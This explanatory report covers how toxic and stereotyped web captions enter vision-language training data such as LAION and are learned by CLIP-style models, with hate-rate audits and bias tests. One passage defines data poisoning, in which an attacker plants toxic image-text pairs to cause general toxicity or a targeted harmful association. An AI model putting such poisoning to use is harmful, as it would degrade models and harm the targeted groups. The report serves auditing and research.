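# Toxic captions in vision-language training data: what models learn from them and how attackers could exploit it

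## How do models learn from web captions what images mean?

A vision-language model is an AI model that relates images and text. Some of these models match pictures with words, some describe pictures, and others make pictures from a written prompt. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, which are images with their accompanying text, collected mostly from the web. At that scale nobody reads all the texts. Some are toxic captions, which contain hateful, threatening, sexually degrading or otherwise abusive language, and others repeat stereotypes in polite language. The effect of such captions on a model depends on how developers collect the pairs and how they train the model on them.

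### From a web page to a training set

When a shop puts a photograph of sunglasses on its site, the page's code contains an image tag with the photograph's address. The tag can also carry a short description, called alt-text. Browsers show the alt-text when the picture fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud for people who cannot see the picture. Search engines also use it, and Google tells site owners that alt-text is the most important metadata they can give an image. Google also warns them against "keyword stuffing", and gives the example of a puppy photograph whose alt-text includes "doggies", "labrador", "pointer" and "cheap dogfood".

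The shop therefore has a commercial reason to write for the search engine, and it often does. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. They traced about 155 million pairs to the image-sharing site Pinterest and 140 million to Shopify, whose shopkeepers tend to write alt-text to improve their search ranking. Another 72 million came from SlidePlayer, a PowerPoint-sharing site that seems to generate alt-text automatically from the words on the slides. In one of Buschek and Thorp's examples, the text beside a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses gives the product's name and a swimwear brand but doesn't otherwise describe the picture.

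Many images on the web have careless alt-text or none. WebAIM (2025), an organisation that tests websites for accessibility, checked the home pages of a million popular sites and found that 18.5% of images had no alt-text. Of the images that did, 13.4% had something questionable or repetitive, such as a file name or the single word "graphic". A year later, more than one image in four still had missing, questionable or repetitive alt-text, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Buschek and Thorp report that under 40% of images on the web as a whole have alt-text. Their figure may be closer to WebAIM's than it looks, because popular home pages are probably better kept than the rest of the web, and WebAIM does not count a deliberately empty description as missing.

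The next step is to collect the tags. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION, a German non-profit, built its datasets from this archive. LAION's software searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alt-text, guessed the language of each text and downloaded the image. It then discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and suspect files.

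The next step, CLIP filtering, removed far more. CLIP is a method that OpenAI published in 2021, and models trained with it are also called CLIP. A CLIP model converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text into another list of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how closely they point in the same direction, from -1 to 1. LAION's developers computed this score for every pair and kept the pairs above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M, the dataset of 400 million pairs introduced in *LAION-400M* (2021). According to the dataset's entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, people had looked at sample pairs and judged that pictures and texts above that score generally belonged together. The entry dates the underlying web pages to between 2014 and 2021. The developers lowered the threshold to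 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B with 2.32 billion pairs, and to 0.26 for other languages. These thresholds removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs.

These numbers are meaningful only for the model that computes them. DataComp, a later benchmark for building such datasets, has a filter that keeps the best-scoring 30% of a raw pool. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the cut-off for that 30% is 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of LAION-5B lies within 0.01 of the threshold, so raising the cut-off by just 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs. The score measures only how well a text fits its picture, so an abusive text may still score well.

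LAION published the result as an index. Each row holds an image's address, caption, height and width, the similarity score, and automatic estimates of whether the image has a watermark or sexual content. The images stay on their original sites. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads them from there, perhaps years later, when some have vanished and others may have changed.

### The contrastive loss

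OpenAI collected its training set in a similar way. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. They first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write such varied things next to pictures that the exact wording is hard to predict. They then gave the model the easier task of matching each text in a batch to its image.

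In each training step, the software draws a batch of N image-text pairs; Radford and colleagues used 32,768. One neural network, the image encoder, turns each image into an embedding, and a second, the text encoder, does the same for each text. The software scales every embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives N² scores, N for true pairs and the rest for mismatches. The software then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and mismatches score lower.

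The quantity that the training reduces is the contrastive loss. If s_ij stands for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for text i, out of all N images. The loss is zero only if all these probabilities are 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Its inverse is a scale factor that multiplies every similarity. The model learns this factor during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

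When a caption containing "poodle" appears in a batch, the image paired with it usually shows a poodle, and the adjustment moves the two embeddings closer together. The same step pushes the caption away from the bridges, handbags and football teams in the rest of the batch, and pushes hardest against the images the model was most likely to mismatch with it. Each step changes very little, but all captions pass through one text encoder and all images through one image encoder, so recurring adjustments add up while accidental ones tend to cancel. After many batches, texts with "poodle" lie near pictures of poodles, including pictures that were never in the training set. In the same way, if an insult recurs in captions for photographs of people from one ethnic group, the model learns a harmful association between them, regardless of who wrote the captions or why.

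There is an exact result about where this process leads. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a proof that the loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, is lowest when the scaled similarity g of an image x and a text y equals

$$g^{*}(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

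This is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose an insult appears in one in 10,000 captions across a dataset, but in one in 500 captions for photographs of a certain group. The insult is then twenty times as frequent for that group as in the dataset overall, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3. With a scale factor of 100, this gives a difference of 0.03 in cosine similarity compared with a word that is no more common for this group than for anyone else. This is only an approximation, because the formula applies to whole captions rather than single words. Because the formula divides by the overall frequency of the text, a word can have a strong link to one kind of image even when, as in this example, 499 out of 500 captions for those images do not contain it.

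Real models only approximate this optimum. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of learning from several kinds of data, notes that embeddings of limited length cannot always reproduce the full table of co-occurrences. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that what models usefully learn need not be pointwise mutual information. For pairs that never occur together, this quantity is minus infinity, which no cosine similarity can reach, and closer approximations to mutual information do not seem to yield better embeddings. That argument concerns models trained to match altered copies of the same image, where unrelated pairs never occur. Captions divide possible pairs from impossible ones less sharply, since "a photo of dogs" would suit millions of pictures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) also derives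 the same optimum for a variant of the loss that judges each pair separately, and SigLIP, a common successor to CLIP, uses a loss of this type. The formula is best taken as the direction in which training pushes a model, without a guarantee that the model reaches the optimum.

How well a model learns a concept depends on the number of examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal improvement required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million. They studied concepts such as fish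 and flowers and did not measure abuse, but if harmful associations follow the same pattern, a model would learn a very rare insult poorly even where the insult's ratio is high. This effect would oppose the effect of rarity described above, and the formula alone cannot show which is stronger.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories it was not trained to classify, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each possible label, such as "A photo of a poodle" and "A photo of a spaniel". The text encoder embeds each text, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples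 that earlier systems had trained on.

To turn similarities into probabilities, the software multiplies them by the scale factor and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total. Say the picture has a similarity of 0.25 with the first text and 0.22 with the second. Multiplied by the usual factor of 100, these become 25 and 22, and

$$\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{22}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95$$

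The first label gets about 95% and the second about 5%. Without the scale factor, the split would have been 51 to 49. With it, even a gap of 0.01 gives 73 to 27. Similarities in CLIP models fall in a narrow range. Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 pairs scoring above 0.5 among the billions in LAION-5B. Gaps of this size are therefore common, and they determine the label. The imaginary insult in the last example, which was twenty times over-represented in one group's captions, had an advantage of 0.03.

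The 95% is a share among the labels on the list, and the shares always add up to 100%. If every label is degrading, a degrading label gets the largest share, even if they all fit the picture poorly.

### From CLIP to other models

Developers mostly use CLIP's encoders as parts of other systems, because training an encoder from scratch is expensive. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes several systems that accept images and reply in text. In BLIP-2, which can write captions, an image encoder such as CLIP's produces embeddings, and a comparatively small network converts them into a form that a large language model can take as input. The developers train only this small network and leave the encoder and language model unchanged. MiniGPT-4, a chat assistant that accepts images, takes its image encoder from BLIP-2 and connects it to a language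 model through a single added network layer. Its first and longer round of training used about five million image-text pairs, some of them from LAION, and took around ten hours on four graphics processors. Qwen-VL follows the same general plan.

An association learned from captions can pass from the image encoder to the language model in such an assistant, but in a different form. The language model learned its words from other text, and the encoder supplies embeddings that reflect which pictures resemble each other. If the captions led the encoder to place photographs of one group close to photographs of crime, the language model receives embeddings that are already close together, and the brief training of the connecting part may do little to separate them.

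Text-to-image models are exposed to web captions in two ways. They can use a CLIP text encoder to read the prompt, as the first versions of Stable Diffusion did, and they train on scraped image-caption pairs themselves. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en and two smaller selections from LAION-5B, one of which consists of images that a CLIP-based scoring program rated as attractive. Text-to-image models can also be part of larger systems. MiniGPT-5, an extension of MiniGPT-4, passes its output to a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion so that it can answer with pictures.

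CLIP may influence even models that contain no part of it, because it is also used to filter training data. LAION's developers used OpenAI's CLIP model to decide which image-caption pairs to keep, so the captions in CLIP's undisclosed training set shaped the contents of LAION's dataset. Buschek and Thorp call this circular, and it affects every model trained on LAION.

### What has changed since 2021

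The training objective has changed less than the data. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* finds the same family of loss functions across the later systems it reviews, which differ in dataset and task. The largest known change to the data is recaptioning, in which a model writes new descriptions to replace scraped captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed noisy and inaccurate captions for the way image generators ignored parts of a prompt, and trained a captioning model to fix this. OpenAI then relabelled the training images for DALL-E 3, its image generator released in 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, it had first compared three trial models, one trained on the original captions, one on short synthetic captions and one on detailed synthetic captions.

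Developers still use scraped text, however. Bordes and colleagues describe experiments in which CLIP trained well on a mixture of real and synthetic captions, but the benefit levelled off on very large datasets because the synthetic captions were too alike. Alt-text is messy but more varied. Captioning models also need training data, and BLIP-2 and its relatives learned partly from scraped pairs.

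Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading commercial models still depend on alt-text. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues complained in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) that the papers behind Google's ALIGN, Imagen and Parti withheld critical details of their training data. OpenAI never released the dataset behind CLIP either, and a 2026 textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, still directs readers who want to reproduce the method to LAION. Most of the evidence about captions that can be checked therefore comes from LAION's datasets and the models trained on them, and conclusions about closed models rest on analogy with those.

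### Toxic text, stereotypes and imbalance

People often use "bias" for several faults in a dataset. Toxic text is the easiest to point to because it appears in the caption itself. Birhane and colleagues define hateful speech as speech that attacks people over attributes such as race, religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. The software they used gives a text separate scores for being hateful, targeting a specific group of people and being aggressive. One caption in LAION-400M, which reads like a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants, scored 0.90 for hate but only 0.02 for being targeted, so whether a caption counts as toxic can depend heavily on the definition.

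A model can learn a stereotype even if no caption is offensive. If "nurse" mostly appears with pictures of women and "engineer" with pictures of men, each caption may be true and harmless, but the contrastive loss will still tie the words to gender because it responds to such differences in frequency. A list of banned words would not catch this, and the captions may not mention gender, so an auditor has to look at the pictures as well. For this reason, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) marked every person in the dataset's images and labeled each one's perceived gender, whereas earlier work had relied on the pronouns in a subset of the captions.

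Imbalance means only that the dataset contains far more of one thing than another. Captions may not attach degrading or stereotyped words to a group that appears in few images. Judging by Udandarao and colleagues' counts, the model is more likely to recognise and depict members of that group poorly. A dataset can have all three faults, but removing the toxic captions would leave the other two largely unchanged.

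All of this can happen even when the people collecting the data mean no harm. In data poisoning, someone deliberately places examples in a training set to change what the trained model does. An attacker using toxic image-text pairs might aim for general toxicity, where the model produces abusive output more often across many inputs, or for a targeted association, where the model links one chosen image, word or group to a harmful meaning and otherwise behaves as before.

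## How much hateful text do the captions contain?

In 2020, MIT researchers withdrew Tiny Images, a dataset of small pictures labelled with English nouns, after critics found racial slurs among the labels. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) list this withdrawal among the corrections that followed criticism of large image datasets. They add that ImageNet's curators advised removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, and that later projects largely ignored the advice. A person could read the full list of labels for either dataset, but LAION-400M has hundreds of millions of captions, so auditors have to search for particular words or score the captions with software.

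### Word searches in LAION-400M

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page, where anyone could type a few words and see the pictures that a CLIP model matched to them. Users soon complained of pornographic and violent results for harmless queries. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched the 12 September 2021 version for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"). Each word returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites, as did "big" and "small". Some of the pictures they found showed rape scenes.

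The search results might have reflected the biases of the CLIP model that ranked the pictures, so the three researchers downloaded the captions and image addresses of all 413.9 million pairs. They pulled out every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian descent), "Latina" or "nun", and counted how many also had a sexual term in the caption or the image address. The share was 34.1% of 34,516 captions for "Desi", 28.2% of 37,769 for "Latina", and about 16% of 16,766 for "nun".

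These shares are rough. The list of sexual terms had seven entries, among them "hot" and "adult", which also turn up in captions about food and clothing sizes. If the software matched parts of words, it would have counted "photo" and "hotel" as well. Birhane and colleagues concede that real filtering needs a much more sophisticated method. They also give no figure for a neutral word, so it is hard to tell how far a third exceeds the usual share. The word test largely disagrees with LAION's own labels for sexual images, which a CLIP model assigned. Of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs that met the test, the model marked 164 as NSFW ("not safe for work") and 9,327 as unlikely to be. Either the labels missed a great deal of sexual material or the word list caught a great deal of harmless text, and probably both.

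If sexual text does cluster around such words, it matters more than its average rate across the dataset suggests, because the contrastive loss depends on relative frequency.

The researchers also came across harmless pictures whose captions included offensive words, often as extra tags beside an accurate description. This looks like the keyword stuffing that Google warns site owners against.

### How a similarity filter can prefer the worse caption

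CLIP filtering is supposed to keep captions that fit their pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe argued that it can keep a degrading caption and throw away a neutral one. They scored two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" had a cosine similarity of 0.28, so LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 would have excluded it. A caption that called Collins "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a plain description of him as a former president scored below 0.3, while a caption about an "illegal president" born in Kenya scored above it.

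Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to biases built into CLIP. Part of it may also come from how detailed the captions are. The housewife caption mentions a smile and an orange suit, which are visible in the picture, and the false story about Kenya points to Obama in particular, whereas "a former president" could describe dozens of men. Separating the effects of bias and detail would require comparing equally detailed captions across many photographs. The filter would admit the degrading caption whatever the reason for its score. The two cases show that a similarity threshold doesn't protect against abusive captions, but they don't show how often it favours them. Birhane and colleagues call them corner cases, but say such cases were very easy to produce.

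If developers filter new data with models trained on hateful captions, the filters could let more such captions through. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compares four photographs of Black people with the text "A photo of a criminal". A model trained on LAION-400M gave each photograph a similarity to the text below 0.28, the minimum for inclusion in LAION-2B-en. A model trained on LAION-2B-en scored each above 0.28, so a filter that used this model and the same minimum would have accepted the caption.

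### The Hate Content Rate

The same 2023 paper contains the first count of hateful captions in large samples. *Into the LAION's Den*, a revised version published that year, has the same counts and adds a check on image filters.

They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en. LAION distributes the smaller dataset as 32 files and the larger as 128. From each file the team drew 100,000 random rows, which gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran every caption through the hate-speech detector of pysentimiento, a free software library, which produces the hateful, targeted and aggressive scores, each between 0 and 1. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold t:

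$$\mathrm{HCR}(t)=100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[p_i>t\right]$$

N is the number of captions in the sample, and p_i is the score of caption i. The term in the sum equals 1 if p_i is above t and 0 otherwise. In the main comparison, p_i is the highest of a caption's three scores and t is 0.5, so a caption counts if any of its scores is above 0.5.

| Dataset | Captions sampled | Share flagged | 95% interval | Approximate number in the whole dataset |
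|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% | 1.2 million |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% | 8 million |

The detector flagged about three captions in a thousand in each dataset. Both versions of the paper report that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%" with scale. This is a relative increase in a rate that stays well below 1%, and it amounts to 46 more captions in every 100,000. The 12% is conservative because it compares the bottom of LAION-2B-en's interval with the top of LAION-400M's. The central estimates differ by about 15%.

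Most of the increase in the number of flagged captions comes from the dataset's larger size. At LAION-400M's rate, LAION-2B-en would have had about 6.9 million flagged captions, and its higher rate adds roughly 1.1 million. Many of the eight million may be repeats, since earlier work that Birhane and colleagues cite found that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates.

The difference between the datasets is too consistent to be an accident of sampling. The team calculated the rate for each of the 160 files, and it ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en. These ranges overlap, but the averages are more than two and a half standard deviations apart. LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at every threshold. The hateful score alone gives the same averages of 0.298% and 0.344%, so the targeted and aggressive scores can have added very few captions.

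### Why the larger dataset had the higher rate

Birhane and colleagues suggest two causes. LAION's software may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach billions of pairs. The looser similarity threshold of 0.28 may also have contributed. When building LAION-400M, the developers found that 0.28 or 0.29 seemed acceptable in many cases, but chose 0.3 to be careful. Birhane and colleagues found no clear reason for the later change, and suspect the developers wanted to get past five billion pairs.

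Neither version of the paper tests these explanations. The second would be easy to check, because LAION publishes the similarity score of every pair. If the rate among LAION-2B-en pairs above 0.3 matched that of LAION-400M, the looser threshold would be the likely explanation. The rates might not match, because the 2021 examples suggest that a lower threshold also lets in neutral captions, such as the one that called Collins an astronaut.

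The two datasets differ in size, threshold and perhaps source material, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. A bigger dataset built with the old threshold from the same kind of pages might have had the same rate of hateful text as the smaller one. Two datasets are too few to support the phrase "hate scaling laws" in the first version's title.

### Filtering on images alone

LAION gives each pair in LAION-2B-en a score for how likely the image is to be unsafe, and recommends removing images that score 0.5 or more. The classifier that produces this score was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images, but it does not use the caption. Birhane and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.227 with pysentimiento's hateful score for the caption and 0.076 with its aggressive score.

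Of the images that LAION's classifier marked as unsafe, 6.25% had a caption with a hateful score above 0.5, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Hateful captions are therefore about 26 times as common beside unsafe images, but unsafe images are rare. Together with the overall rate of 0.344%, these figures imply that filtering out the unsafe images would remove only about three in ten of the hateful captions, leaving more than five million in LAION-2B-en.

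Some of the remaining captions are extreme. In the samples they read, Birhane and colleagues found texts about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures. An obscene caption about a stripper belongs to an image whose web address describes a stock photograph of a gorilla with her baby. A filter that checks only images would have no reason to remove that picture. The researchers recommend filtering on text and images together. They also want datasets to include the raw scores of several detectors, so that users can choose a threshold to suit their purpose, such as a stricter one for a model that will illustrate children's stories.

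### Errors in the detector

The intervals in the table account for sampling error but not for the detector's mistakes. Pysentimiento was not designed for captions. When *pysentimiento* (Pérez, Giudici and Luque, 2021) first described the library, it classified sentiment and emotion in tweets, and hate-speech detection was still planned. The detector added later was trained on a 2019 competition dataset about hatred of women and immigrants. That dataset also comes from Twitter, according to *RoBERTuito* (2021), a paper on a Spanish language model that uses the same data. Alt-text is a different kind of writing, full of product names, headlines and strings of tags.

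*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* prints five captions that each exceed 0.5 on at least one of the detector's scores. Two describe rough or violent pornography. The other three are the political headline about illegal immigrants, a joke that a man should burn his trousers, and a description of a T-shirt with a rude slogan. Another caption that the detector classified as hateful begins with a restaurant's name and continues with dozens of tags, including "thebeatles", "civilrights", "nazi" and "taliban". These examples are far too few to give an error rate, but they show that the flagged captions include several kinds of text.

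Because hateful captions are so rare, small error rates have large effects on the estimates. If the detector wrongly flagged two harmless captions in every thousand and missed no hateful ones, its mistakes would make up 0.2% of all captions and two thirds of everything it flagged in LAION-400M. The true rates would be about 0.10% in LAION-400M and 0.14% in LAION-2B-en. Hateful text would then be much rarer than the table suggests, but its relative rise from one dataset to the other would be nearly 50%. But if LAION-2B-en simply has more political headlines and T-shirts that the detector wrongly flags, part of the rise is spurious. Settling this would require people to read a large sample of flagged captions.

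In 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* repeated the measurement on almost all of LAION-400M, using the 375.7 million pairs whose images were still available in September 2022. Its results agree with those of 2023, which rules out an unlucky sample, but it used the same detector, so the detector's faults affect both studies. It also found that captions of images showing women had higher hateful scores, which may partly be because the detector was trained to look for hatred of women. Many of the highest hateful scores belonged to sexual text, so much of what the Hate Content Rate counts is probably pornographic. Some of that text would not be hate speech in the strict sense, though sexually degrading text is still toxic.

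Detectors like this one also make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. Birhane and colleagues cite Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found racial bias in every hate-speech dataset they examined. Classifiers trained on that data flagged tweets in African-American English as abusive substantially more often. Birhane and colleagues knew of no test of pysentimiento on varieties of English, so the effect on their figures is unknown. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in newer software, the reward models that developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often when the text was in African American Language than when it was in mainstream white English.

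Even perfect software would need an agreed definition of hate. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) asked people from several cultures to judge 300 memes, each available in five languages, and found that cultural background significantly affected the judgements. They also tested five large vision-language models, whose outputs matched the American annotators' judgements more closely than the others', even when the meme and the instructions were in another culture's main language. A single hate rate for a worldwide dataset therefore reflects one culture's view of what is hateful.

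### Results from a different detector

Birhane and colleagues asked others to repeat their comparison with other detectors. The nearest thing is a count in *DataComp* (2023), the paper behind the benchmark of that name. Its developers ran Detoxify, a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments, on a million web captions that had not gone through CLIP filtering. The outcome depended heavily on the category and the threshold:

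| Detoxify category | Flagged at threshold 0.1 | Flagged at threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Insult | 1.4% | 35.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Obscene | 0.8% | 33.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Severe toxicity | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The lower threshold flags a third of web captions as insults, which is surely too many, so it is useless for counting. At 0.1, the share of captions flagged as identity attacks, the category closest to hate speech, is near the 0.3% that pysentimiento flagged in the LAION datasets. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the detectors, thresholds and captions all differ. DataComp's developers had no correct labels to compare with, so they chose 0.1 after reading samples, and they still saw explicit captions that scored below it. Detoxify handled acronyms, innuendo and text in several languages poorly.

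A separate estimate, based on source websites, also suggests that such filters miss a lot. *Who's in and who's out?* found that about 130 million of the 12.8 billion pairs in DataComp's pool came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW, although the pool had already gone through text and image filters. It also found sexually explicit captions that the text filter had missed.

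### Stereotypes without a toxic word

The caption that called Eileen Collins a housewife contains no insult or slur, so a hate speech detector is unlikely to flag it. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) looked instead at which words occur with queer identity terms in LAION-400M. Most of these terms appeared mainly with other identity terms, but "transsexual", which the study describes as generally derogatory, was strongly associated with sexual words and topics. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that captions about crime accompany pictures of men, and of people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, more often than expected.

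Because the Hate Content Rate leaves all of this out, it is a poor guide to the total amount of harmful material in a dataset, even if every flagged caption is hateful.

### Other languages and closed datasets

LAION-5B has about 3.5 billion pairs outside its English part. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues suggested auditing LAION's multilingual dataset next. Pysentimiento also works in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but these languages make up only about a sixth of that dataset. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the rest since. Hateful captions in Hindi, Arabic or Russian could be rarer or much more common than in English.

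Recent projects have paid more attention to images, partly because researchers found thousands of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. *MONET* (2026) introduces a large dataset drawn partly from LAION-2B-en. Its developers kept only the LAION pairs that remained after LAION's own safety revision, then removed 1.19 million more images that at least one of several detectors had flagged. The safety filters they describe all work on images, an approach that left most hateful captions in place in 2023.

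Some papers on cleaning data count toxic text. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025), for example, reports 892 toxic captions in the training data of LLaVA, a chat assistant that accepts images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) accompanies a release of newly written captions that leaves safety filtering to whoever trains on them.

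Outsiders can't audit the captions in closed datasets. Google trained its image generator Imagen on about 460 million internal image-text pairs and some 400 million from LAION. Its researchers wrote that they had filtered part of the data to remove pornography and toxic language, but they gave no rates. They also cited the 2021 audit of LAION-400M when they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use, so an audit of open data affected a decision about a closed model. The paper on BASIC, another Google model, does not discuss safety or dataset audits in its 47 pages, though the model's training set was the largest of its kind at the time.

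Estimates that fill these gaps with LAION's figures could be wrong, because rates can differ even between datasets from the same source. Applying the upper end of LAION-400M's interval to LAION-2B-en would have given at most 7.1 million flagged captions, nearly a million too few. A company that filters its text carefully may have a much lower rate than LAION, and one that relies on image filters may have a similar or higher rate.

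## What harmful associations have been found in trained models?

Outsiders can often test a company's model even when the dataset it was trained on is closed. OpenAI, for example, released its CLIP models, and researchers have since run thousands of photographs of people through them to see which words the models associate with which people. The best-known results date from 2021 to 2023 and concern CLIP or systems built on it. In studies of later chat assistants, some refused blunt questions about people, but stereotypes persisted in their less direct answers.

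### Crime and animal labels

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test by OpenAI of its own model. The researchers used one of the larger CLIP models to classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They used 21 labels for zero-shot classification. Fourteen combined a gender with one of FairFace's seven racial categories, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

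The model picked a non-human label for 4.9% of all faces, and a crime-related label for 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The rates differed widely by racial group:

| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
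| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces got a non-human label almost twice as often as Indian faces, the next highest group, and more than twice as often as White faces. The crime-related results are harder to interpret. White and Indian faces got a crime-related label about a quarter of the time, much more often than Black faces. The two kinds of label combined were almost equally common for Black, White and Indian faces, so these groups differ mainly in which degrading label they got.

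One possible reason is that the other labels fit badly. If captions seldom mention that someone is white, CLIP will have learned only a weak link between the words "white man" and pictures of white men, making it easier for "suspicious person" to score higher. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this. The raw similarity scores would help to settle it, because they measure how well each label fits on its own.

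The model also gave degrading labels to many children and teenagers. About 18% of people aged 20 or under got a crime-related label and 14% got a non-human one. The list had labels for men and women but none for children, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. For ages 10 to 19, the combined share of crime-related and non-human labels fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their sixties, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.5%. The model was the same in both runs, so the missing label accounted for about half of the teenagers' rate. It can't explain the high non-human rate for Black faces, unless the Black people in the sample were much younger than the others.

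In another test, the same researchers compared photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations and recorded every label above a chosen probability, not only the most probable one. At a cut-off of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Someone who reads only the top label would miss these weak associations, but they could still affect an image search for "nanny", which ranks every picture by its similarity to the word, however low the scores.

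### The red circle

When two groups of people get different labels, something else about their photographs may be responsible. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, avoided this problem by classifying the same pictures twice, with and without a red circle around the person. They had found that a circle makes CLIP respond mainly to whatever is inside it, which is useful for locating objects. They then looked for side effects, using crime labels like OpenAI's alongside neutral ones ("man", "woman", "person") and positive ones ("honest man" and so on). Their pictures were 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 people cropped from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the share of pictures that got a crime-related label from CLIP models with five different image encoders:

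| Image encoder | Generated faces, no circle | Generated faces, circle | COCO people, no circle | COCO people, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px | 63.9% | 80.9% | 29.8% | 47.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2% | 62.9% | 23.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8% | 29.5% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| RN50x16 | 52.9% | 47.7% | 43.0% | 46.9% |

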